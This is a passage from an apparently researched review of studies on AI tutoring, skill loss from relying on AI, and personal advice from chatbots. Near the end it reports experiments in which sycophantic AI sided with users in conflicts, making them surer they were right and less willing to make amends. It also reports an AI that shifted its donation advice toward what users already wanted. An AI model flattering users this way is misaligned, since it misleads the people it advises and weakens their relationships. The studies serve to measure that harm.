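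GPT Tutor was more restrained than GPT Base, but teachers had also given it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. GPT Base had to solve the problems itself, and it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers. Pupils who used it might have done badly in the exam because it had taught them wrong methods.

Evidence in the earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that copying was more to blame than wrong methods. If pupils had picked up wrong methods from GPT Base, they should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, but Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", whereas pupils with GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help or tried an answer of their own. Today's models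 rarely make mistakes on school mathematics, so a plain chatbot would now raise practice scores further and give pupils even less reason to work anything out.

GPT Base was also instructed to tutor, by helping students work through the problem, but it was told to follow their instructions carefully too. Students could ask for the solution and get it, so telling the chatbot to teach was evidently not enough.

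Bastani and colleagues also asked the pupils how they thought they had done in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better than they would have without it, although they scored about the same as pupils without AI. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse, but they had.

The 76% and 48% in the Vesela survey both come from groups that use AI, so the closest comparison is between GPT Tutor and GPT Base. Pupils' impressions seem to have ranked the two correctly, since the group that felt more improvement also scored about 5 points higher in the exam. But all of that advantage came from avoiding harm. Users whose AI challenges them might likewise sense correctly that they are doing better than other users, but be wrong to think they have become sharper.

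### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

Guided Learning is a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that builds understanding before giving answers. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. The researchers randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their ordinary lessons.

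The tutor did use guided dialogue. Questions that helped pupils towards the next step made up 76% of its messages, and direct solutions made up 2%. Only 5% of conversations focused on getting answers. Ghahramani (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the share of pupils' questions seeking solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last. This must be a different measure from the 5%, but both suggest that pupils mostly went along with the questioning.

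An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, tested the pupils before and after. Those in the Guided Learning classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), which would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That is correct by its benchmark, but it partly reflects how slowly pupils in poorer countries usually advance, which on these figures is only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year.

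Teachers planned the lessons, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs at each device and led a class discussion afterwards. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so the training alone can't explain the gain, but the pair work, the discussions or the novelty of the devices might. The trial shows that the combination of Gemini and these lessons worked, but not how much the questioning contributed, because no class used a version of Gemini that simply gave answers.

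Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most, possibly because questions work best for people who have relevant knowledge to recall. The benefit grew by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of prior ability, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Teachers also mentioned gaps in reading and computer skills, which would make any written conversation harder.

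### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo is the AI tutor on the learning site Khan Academy. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied it for two school years in 18 middle schools. The pupils in the study attended extra mathematics sessions because they were behind. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available. The tutor withheld answers and responded with hints and questions.

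Scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. But earlier research on Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo implies similar gains for each hour of practice. Pupils in the comparison grades often used other mathematics software too, so the trial did not isolate the tutor's effect. Khan, the site's founder, prefers to focus on a larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*: 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. That figure is also for the whole programme.

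Nearly every pupil (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once in the second year, but few had much of a dialogue with it. The median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but use did not noticeably change.

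Such low use could hide a real benefit. Suppose consulting Khanmigo in every session with a mistake would add 0.26 standard deviations, the gain in Sierra Leone, and that the benefit shrinks in proportion to use. At 17% use, it would add about 0.04, which would be hard to identify within a total of 0.06 to 0.08. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well guided dialogue works for pupils who take part in it. Chalkbeat, an education news site, quotes Oreopoulos as saying that the technology is ready for keen pupils, but "most students don't use it that way".

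One article said that pupils largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers, according to a summary of press coverage on EdWorkingPapers, the site that hosts the paper. That explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Every pupil with Khanmigo had the version that withheld answers, so nobody knows whether they would have made more use of one that gave answers more readily, or whether they would have learned anything from doing so.

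### Why the results differ

All three of these tutors asked questions or gave hints, but the trials differed in almost everything else.

| | Turkey | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to the tutor | The same exercises with books and notes | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary extra sessions, often with other software |
| Teachers' part | Wrote the problems, solutions and lists of mistakes | Planned the lessons and led discussions | Supervised small groups |
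| Use | Four practice periods | About 15 hours on average | A third of practice days for the median pupil |
| Test | Exam straight after practice | Tests before and after the trial | The district's regular tests |
| Gain in standard deviations | About 0 | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |

The obvious explanation for the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee is the amount of use. Google and Fab AI also say that pupils benefited more the more they used Guided Learning, by 0.016 standard deviations an hour. But the average gain of 0.258 divided by the average 15 hours of use is 0.017, so the hourly figure seems to spread the average gain evenly over the time spent. It is not independent evidence that the fifteenth hour helped as much as the first.

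Other research also gives reason to doubt that more use is enough. Oreopoulos and Low describe research in which human tutors got pupils to use a reading platform more but did not raise their achievement. In their own small experiment, they required some pupils to use an AI tutor after making mistakes. AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but the gain on a test a week later was small and uncertain. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, an analysis of many university studies, found no significant difference between short and long periods of AI use, or between different AI products.

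What teachers do may matter more. In Sierra Leone, teachers gave pupils a reason to answer the AI's questions by having the class discuss the topic afterwards. In Tennessee, pupils largely decided for themselves whether to ask for help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly suggests that, in AI mentoring for disadvantaged students outside mathematics, the rules and the setting may matter more than which AI model people use. The rules barred ready-made answers and emphasised strategy and reflection, and the mentoring supported students' ability to manage their own learning.

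The benefit probably also depends on what the AI replaces. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in rural areas, and Oreopoulos and Low note that educational software has tended to help most where it replaces weak teaching. Similarly, someone facing a personal decision who would otherwise have talked to a wise friend may gain less from a questioning chatbot than someone who would have decided alone.

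Differences between the tests are a less convincing explanation. Pupils usually improve most on tests that closely match what they practised, and the match was closest in Turkey, where GPT Tutor made no clear difference. But those exams came within minutes of the practice, so they could not detect benefits that take weeks to appear.

### From school mathematics to personal decisions

These trials provide only weak evidence that being challenged by an AI improves personal judgement. Two of their lessons probably do apply to personal decisions: people who get answers whenever they ask may learn less than they think, and an AI that offers good questions achieves little if people ignore them. Neither shows that someone who answers the questions will make better decisions about jobs, homes or relationships.

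Age is probably not the main obstacle. Oreopoulos and Low also describe an experiment in which Harvard undergraduates learned about twice as much physics from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed class, according to a test taken immediately afterwards. But in physics, as in school mathematics, a tutor's designers know the answers in advance.

GPT Tutor could give useful hints because teachers had told it the solution and the usual mistakes. Nobody can give an AI the same information about a quarrel between two sisters. The AI has only one side of the story and may not know what happened, and the right response depends partly on what each sister wants. It can still ask what the other sister would say, which is often worthwhile. But it can't tell whether the user's answer is correct, so it can't guide the user towards the truth as GPT Tutor guided pupils towards the equation of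 a line.

The tutors' questions also differed from the challenges in the survey. A tutor's questions mostly help a pupil reach an agreed answer, while someone who has decided to end a marriage may need an AI to dispute the decision or leave it alone. The experiment on contrastive explanations is closer to the survey's challenges because the AI responded to a mistake that people were likely to make, but it still had a known answer to judge the mistake against.

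Chick's argument about repetition is also harder to apply to decisions people rarely make. Turkish pupils practised one problem and then met another much like it, but few people decide whether to move to another city more than a handful of times. For questioning to help with such decisions, people would need to learn a general habit from it, such as looking for the best reason against their preferred option. They could practise that on small decisions as well as large ones. But the school trials tested only mathematics, so they can't show whether a habit learned from an AI's questions spreads to other parts of life.

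Adults have an advantage over the pupils in Tennessee because they choose the problem and usually care about it. The Vesela respondents who wanted help without instructions might answer an AI's questions more willingly than a 12-year-old in a compulsory session. But adults can avoid the questions more easily. In Turkey, a teacher and another member of staff watched each class to make sure nobody opened another website. A daily AI user who tires of being questioned can get a direct answer from another chatbot in seconds.

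## Does handing tasks to AI reduce learning and independence?

People often learn less about a task when they hand it to AI, and in short experiments they also gave up sooner once they no longer had the AI. There is less evidence that people lose skills they already had. In the Vesela survey, 58% of those who had handed over six or more tasks said they had skipped learning something, compared with 22% of the lightest users, though the first group also had more chances to skip something.

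Navigation shows the difference between never learning a skill, losing it and giving up. Someone who has followed phone directions since moving to a city may never learn its layout. A taxi driver who starts using them after twenty years may forget streets they once knew. When the signal drops, either may pull over and wait, even if they could have worked out the route.

Only the taxi driver fits Chick's comparison of ability to an unused muscle. Chick's remark that nothing replaces repetition applies better to the newcomer, who never practised. The person who pulls over may still have the skill but not try to use it.

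### Never learning the skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using AI affects programmers' learning of an unfamiliar tool, which they often have to do at work. The 52 participants had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several jobs at once, and had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Half could ask an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

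People with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 7 points. AI did not make people significantly faster on average, but all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

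Programmers seem to have learned much of the material from their mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median programmer with it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio handles waiting, and fixing them required learning an idea that the quiz tested. The gap in quiz scores between the two groups was widest on questions about finding faults in code.

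Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
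| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged 69%, and the other 12 averaged 33%. Together they averaged 51%, so the programmers without AI must have scored about 66%. People who used the AI to understand Trio did about as well as people who had no AI.

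Four people had the AI write everything. Two others did the same but then asked questions about the result, which took about four and a half minutes more, and they scored 47 percentage points higher. But the groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so those two may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Retyping the AI's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as people who pasted it.

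The programmers had little reason to learn Trio, because Shen and Tamkin told them to finish as quickly as possible and paid everyone the same $150. Many daily AI users are in a similar position when they want a working spreadsheet and don't care how the formula works. The programmers might have asked more questions if they had worked at a company that expected them to use Trio for years.

People with AI also rated their own learning lower than people without it did, and some said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. So they had at least some idea of what they had missed, which is a reason to give more weight to the Vesela respondents who said they had skipped learning something than to those who said they had become sharper.

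Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI access reduces learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains went mainly to people who had asked the assistant for explanations. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access. But in an experiment by Barcaui with 120 undergraduates, those with unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. The Turkish pupils with a plain chatbot also did worse in their exams than pupils with only books and notes.

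This disagreement could come from differences in how much of the thinking people do themselves. But Fan points out that researchers have randomly assigned access to AI and the style of its replies, never how much thinking people do. People can still click through a chatbot's hints without thinking, or stop to check each step when it gives them answers.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement, except among users linked to the teams for two elite competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. The paper attributes this exception to competitions without AI, which select people who use AI to supplement their practice and exclude those who let it replace practice. That is plausible, but the elite users may also differ from the rest in talent, coaching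 or hours of practice.

### Losing a skill

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried that over-reliance on AI would erode skills they already have. A quarter of the youngest Claude users Anthropic interviewed said that one of their skills had already declined, but neither this figure nor the survey's figures come from a test of skill.

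The best-known test of whether AI weakens an existing skill involves colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied whether examinations done without AI changed after four Polish centres began using AI in others.

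*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI arrived. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers quoted in The Hospitalist, so they were already skilled.

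This study was observational, so the doctors may have found fewer adenomas for other reasons. The Science Media Centre (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointing out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. The doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier.

Osmani reports that 648 of the 1,382 examinations were done without AI, so the other 734 presumably used it. Doctors may also have saved the AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, which would have left fewer to find in the examinations without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports that AI exposure was still associated with lower detection in an analysis that included patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, where 1 would mean no difference). Sánchez nevertheless lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible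 explanations.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more in centres where it had started higher, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that happens to have three unusually good months will tend to do worse in the next three, even without new equipment.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres.

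| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly between the periods before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

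Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, AI may make doctors less watchful while they are used to having it, and the effect may fade once it is gone. Yuichi Mori, an author of both papers, is well placed to compare them, but the Norwegian trial could not show a temporary dip because it did not include examinations without AI during the period of AI use.

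The experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skills simply because they never came to rely on the AI. It did not raise their detection rate even while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

AI might help beginners build the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI. But the study covered only six doctors and used existing records. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also seemed to improve, from 31.9% to 36.3%, but nearly all of that difference disappeared after adjustment.

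Chick's muscle analogy therefore doesn't fit the Polish result very well, even if AI did cause it. Wasted muscle takes time to rebuild, whereas a doctor who has grown used to AI's help may only need to remember that they are working without it.

### Giving up sooner

Of all this research, the three online experiments by Liu and colleagues come closest to testing independence. Two were on fractions and one was on reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 available beside the problems. In the fraction experiments, it already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

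People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so anyone who skipped had chosen not to even guess. The table shows the results for the three final problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, never had AI | Solved, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
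| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying. The check removed about 26% of the group without AI and 3% of the group with it, which left more weak solvers among the AI users. The second experiment screened people with a test they took before the AI was available, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance.

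In all three experiments, extra skipping can account for only about half of the lost correct answers. In the reading experiment, for example, people who had lost the AI had a solve rate 13 points lower and a skip rate 7 points higher, so their rate of wrong answers must have been about 6 points higher. Scores fell partly because people didn't try and partly because they tried and failed. For fractions, some of the failures may come from lack of practice, because people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems by themselves.

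How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people who never had AI.

But such comparisons can be misleading. The 37 people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, while people who never had access to AI solved 77%. Both groups had worked alone, so that can't explain the 12-point difference. People who choose not to use an available AI are probably more able or more determined, even though the groups' scores did not differ significantly on the short initial test. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of people who ask only for hints.

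Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people might give up. One is that AI changes their sense of how long a problem should take. After getting a dozen answers in seconds, spending two minutes on a fraction problem feels slow. The other is that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they can, so they have less reason to keep trying.

Annoyance is another possible reason. People had lost a useful tool halfway through a paid task, and some may have lost patience with the task. In the second experiment, the group without AI also lost a panel from the screen, but it contained only three solutions they had already seen, so losing it would hardly have bothered anyone.

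The final problems were similar to the earlier ones and came immediately after the AI was removed. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow with months of use. The experiments also don't show that someone who gives up on fractions will give up sooner on a difficult conversation or a broken tap.

### Surveys of AI use and thinking

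Unlike these experiments, surveys can measure habits formed over months or years. Three surveys link AI use to weaker or less frequent critical thinking, but none shows that AI was the cause.

Gerlich (2025) published a study of AI use and critical thinking in the journal *Societies*. James (2026), in *A 2025 study of over 600 people found a correlation*, says its main result was that the people who relied most on AI tools tended to score lowest on critical thinking, with the widest gap among the young. AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who find careful reasoning difficult may turn to AI more often. The second explanation could also account for the wider gap among the young, if those who struggle are quicker to adopt new tools at 20 than at 60.

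Lee and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their effort during particular tasks. Workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, describe this as a shift from working things out to evaluating what the AI had produced. The workers reported how much they had thought, not how well they could think. The kind of task could also explain both the confidence and the lack of effort. For example, someone who trusts AI to format a table may sensibly give the task little thought.

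Choudhuri and colleagues themselves surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities in spring 2025. The students answered questions about their trust in AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three habits of mind. A student one standard deviation higher in routine use was, on average, this much lower in each habit:

- 0.66 standard deviations in reflection, which includes noticing gaps in one's own understanding
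- 0.41 in critical thinking, measured as openness to other views and readiness to question claims
- 0.21 in the need to understand why something works

These differences are large for a survey of this kind, especially the one for reflection. A tendency to agree with every statement is a poor explanation for them, because students who did so would have reported both heavy AI use and good habits. That would have produced a positive link between the two, but the link was negative.

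The direction of the effect is still unknown. Choudhuri and colleagues built a statistical model in which trust leads to use and use weakens the habits, then checked how well the answers fitted it. But they collected all the answers at one time, so the weak habits could have come first. A student who has never cared why a formula works has an obvious reason to let AI do the homework. They acknowledge that they can report only associations, although their title includes the word "impacts".

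They also found that students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers were more prone to disengage, and that experience with AI did not protect them. This result is harder to explain by laziness. The students most at risk may be keen early users rather than those trying to avoid the work. Testing the same students at the start and end of a degree would help show whether their habits were weaker before they began using AI heavily.

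### The case for handing tasks over

People have long let tools do some of their thinking, often for good reasons. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software freed professionals from raw calculation so that they could work on better tax strategies. Someone who skips learning spreadsheet formulas may also use the time to learn Spanish. If so, some of the 58% in the Vesela survey made a good choice.

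Some skills also stop being necessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Chehade adds that people have to work towards such solutions. Until those solutions were available, patients still needed surgeons who could perform open surgery.

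This argument answers Lee and colleagues' finding that people put less thought into work they trust AI to do well, since tools are meant to save effort. It also answers much of the worry about Trio, provided the programmer will never need to understand it. But someone who relies on AI to write code may still have to notice when the code is wrong, and Shen and Tamkin saw the largest gap in finding faults.

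The Polish result looks less alarming if doctors can nearly always use AI. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If AI adds those 14.4 percentage points whenever it is on, and getting used to it lowers the share by 6 points whenever it is off, doctors who use AI in more than about 29% of examinations would find adenomas in more patients overall than if they had never used it. The Polish centres seem to have used it in about 53%.

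Both figures are uncertain and come from different groups of patients. If experienced doctors gain nothing from AI, as in Norway, any loss of skill makes their patients worse off. An average can also hide the cases where the AI fails. Sánchez reports a small experiment in which ten breast-screening readers caught 71% of certain cancers on their own, but only 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers.

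The defence of handing tasks to AI is weaker for skills that other learning depends on. A calculator can add fractions, but Liu and colleagues point out that a child who doesn't understand fractions will struggle with algebra. An adult who already understands fractions loses much less by using a calculator.

AI can also take over more of the work than earlier tools could. When calculators did the arithmetic, schools could spend more time on problems that calculators couldn't solve. Fan cites an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, in which students most often delegated creating something (39.8%) or analysing it (30.2%). If students hand over the harder work as well, it is less clear how they will use the time they save. They might take on bigger projects or just finish sooner.

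The defence does not cover giving up, because it assumes that people choose which tasks to hand over. In Lenharo's article, the information scientist Kevin Crowston similarly recommends deciding which skills to maintain and which to outsource. But participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments did not choose to become less willing to try. If that effect lasts, people could lose some independence without having decided that the help was worth it.

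### Letting AI write every difficult message

A 19-year-old might have AI write all their difficult messages, such as an apology to a sister, a complaint to a landlord or a refusal to a friend who wants a loan. If they have hardly ever written such messages themselves, the main risk is that they never learn how. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's emails and performance reviews, but the improvement did not carry over to later work they did alone. Those people seem to have learned little from the better drafts, though they did not necessarily get worse.

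AI can also teach this skill if the person does the writing. Fan describes a 968-person trial by Kumar and colleagues in which people practised empathic communication with an AI that assessed and guided their attempts. The practice improved their performance by 0.98 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 84th percentile. The 19-year-old would probably learn more by writing the apology first and asking the AI what the sister might object to than by asking for a finished apology.

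A 50-year-old who has written such messages for decades has a skill to lose, but no experiment here tested whether they would lose it. The closest evidence is about doctors looking for growths on a screen, a very different task. People also still apologise and refuse in conversation, so they would get some practice. They might become slower at finding the right words on paper but no worse at knowing what to say.

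At either age, the person might stop trying when the AI isn't available. For example, if their sister phones before the apology is ready, they might let it ring even though they could have managed the conversation. Liu and colleagues' results make this plausible a few minutes after someone has relied on AI, but they don't yet show whether it happens after months of reliance. The person could check for signs of it, for instance by counting how often they put off a reply until they can ask a chatbot.

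Whether this matters depends on the message. The purpose of the complaint to the landlord is to get the heating fixed, and AI can write the next complaint too. The apology to the sister is harder to hand over to AI, because most of the task is working out what the writer is sorry for, and she may well ask about it in person.

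## What happens when people take personal decisions to AI?

Most people say they follow personal advice from AI, but the main trial of such advice found no lasting benefit to wellbeing. When an AI takes their side in a quarrel, people become surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also rate it more highly than an AI that criticises them. In the Vesela survey, 70% of respondents involved AI in personal decisions, 73% had used it for something involving another person, and 53% said AI had gone along with them when that didn't help.

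### What people ask

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April, each with a different user. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. The most common subjects were health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and money (11%).

A rate of 6% per conversation is compatible with Vesela's figure of 70% of respondents. If 6% of each person's conversations were requests for personal guidance, about 71% of people would have made at least one within 20 conversations.

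Of the people who asked Claude for guidance, 22% mentioned that they had also looked for support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. Others may have done so without mentioning it. Some told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, and without it they may have had no advice at all.

### Whether they follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The 2,302 participants, a representative sample of UK residents, each talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies and interests.

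Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests the question was easy to say yes to. Someone told to sleep more could truthfully say yes after a few early nights. The researchers did not check what anyone had done, and they acknowledge people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought was expected.

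Luettgau and colleagues were struck by how little the stakes seemed to affect whether people followed AI advice. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the figure was also above 60% for the most consequential advice. But most participants brought fairly minor problems, so these results are weak evidence of how many people would resign or leave a partner because an AI suggested it.

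Giving the AI personal details about participants, such as their age and answers to earlier questions, raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. A chatbot that stores months of conversations with a daily user has far more personal information, so Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger in ordinary use.

Whether people follow AI advice depends partly on its quality. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the badly justified advice.

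People can also follow advice without it changing their decision. A person who already intends to apologise can say they followed a chatbot's advice if it recommends apologising. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI changes a decision about real money. Participants chose how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with GPT-5.5 first, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

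| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, and £10 would be a third of the average donation without advice.

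The AI's suggestions help explain why it made so little difference. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it named an amount in conversations with participants, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The AI had apparently moved a long way towards what people were already willing to give, which is one way an AI can go along with someone without praising them.

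If the same thing happened in the UK trial, some of the 75.6% would be people who did what they already intended to do. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is evidence against this being the full explanation, but they did not vary how surprising the advice was.

### Whether the advice helps

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower wellbeing than those who had talked about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues estimate the difference at −0.09 on a combined score (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). This is unsurprising, since thinking about an illness or a failing relationship is less pleasant than talking about gardening. By the follow-up, the difference had practically disappeared (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04).

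People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in wellbeing than people who didn't. But the same was true of the hobby group, so this does not show that advice on personal problems has any special benefit. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later.

The researchers found no sign of harm either. In every group, symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened meaningfully in about 6% to 8% of people. But the researchers had added a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. The trial therefore shows that one filtered conversation was fairly safe for people in general. It doesn't show whether months of unfiltered advice would be safe for someone in a crisis.

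Because everyone talked to an AI, the trial can't show whether asking an AI is better than asking a friend or deciding alone. It also measured how people felt, not whether they had decided well. Someone who leaves a secure job for a better one may be more anxious three weeks later and still have made the right choice.

AI advice can be good when judged as writing. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked it above Reddit's top-voted advice for effectiveness and warmth. Well-written advice may still leave people's wellbeing unchanged if they already knew what it recommends or if their circumstances prevent them from acting on it.

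### When the AI takes the user's side

AI can have a clearer effect on how people see a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the poster in a conflict adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the poster had done. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own past with an AI that either took their side or did not.

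The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the approving replies than with the disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
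| Real past conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these effects. Participants' letters to the other person showed a similar pattern, with 75% apologising or admitting fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after approving ones. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

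The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people could weigh the AI's opinion against their own memories. But willingness to make amends still fell by half a point, or about 10%, which is notable after a single conversation.

Whether flattery made people's judgement worse depends on who was at fault. The Reddit users' verdict provides a standard for the imagined conflicts, and approving replies moved people away from it. The real conflicts have no such standard. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and an AI that made them less sure of this may have misled them.

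Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral AI for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. So it is unclear how much of each difference came from flattery making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain.

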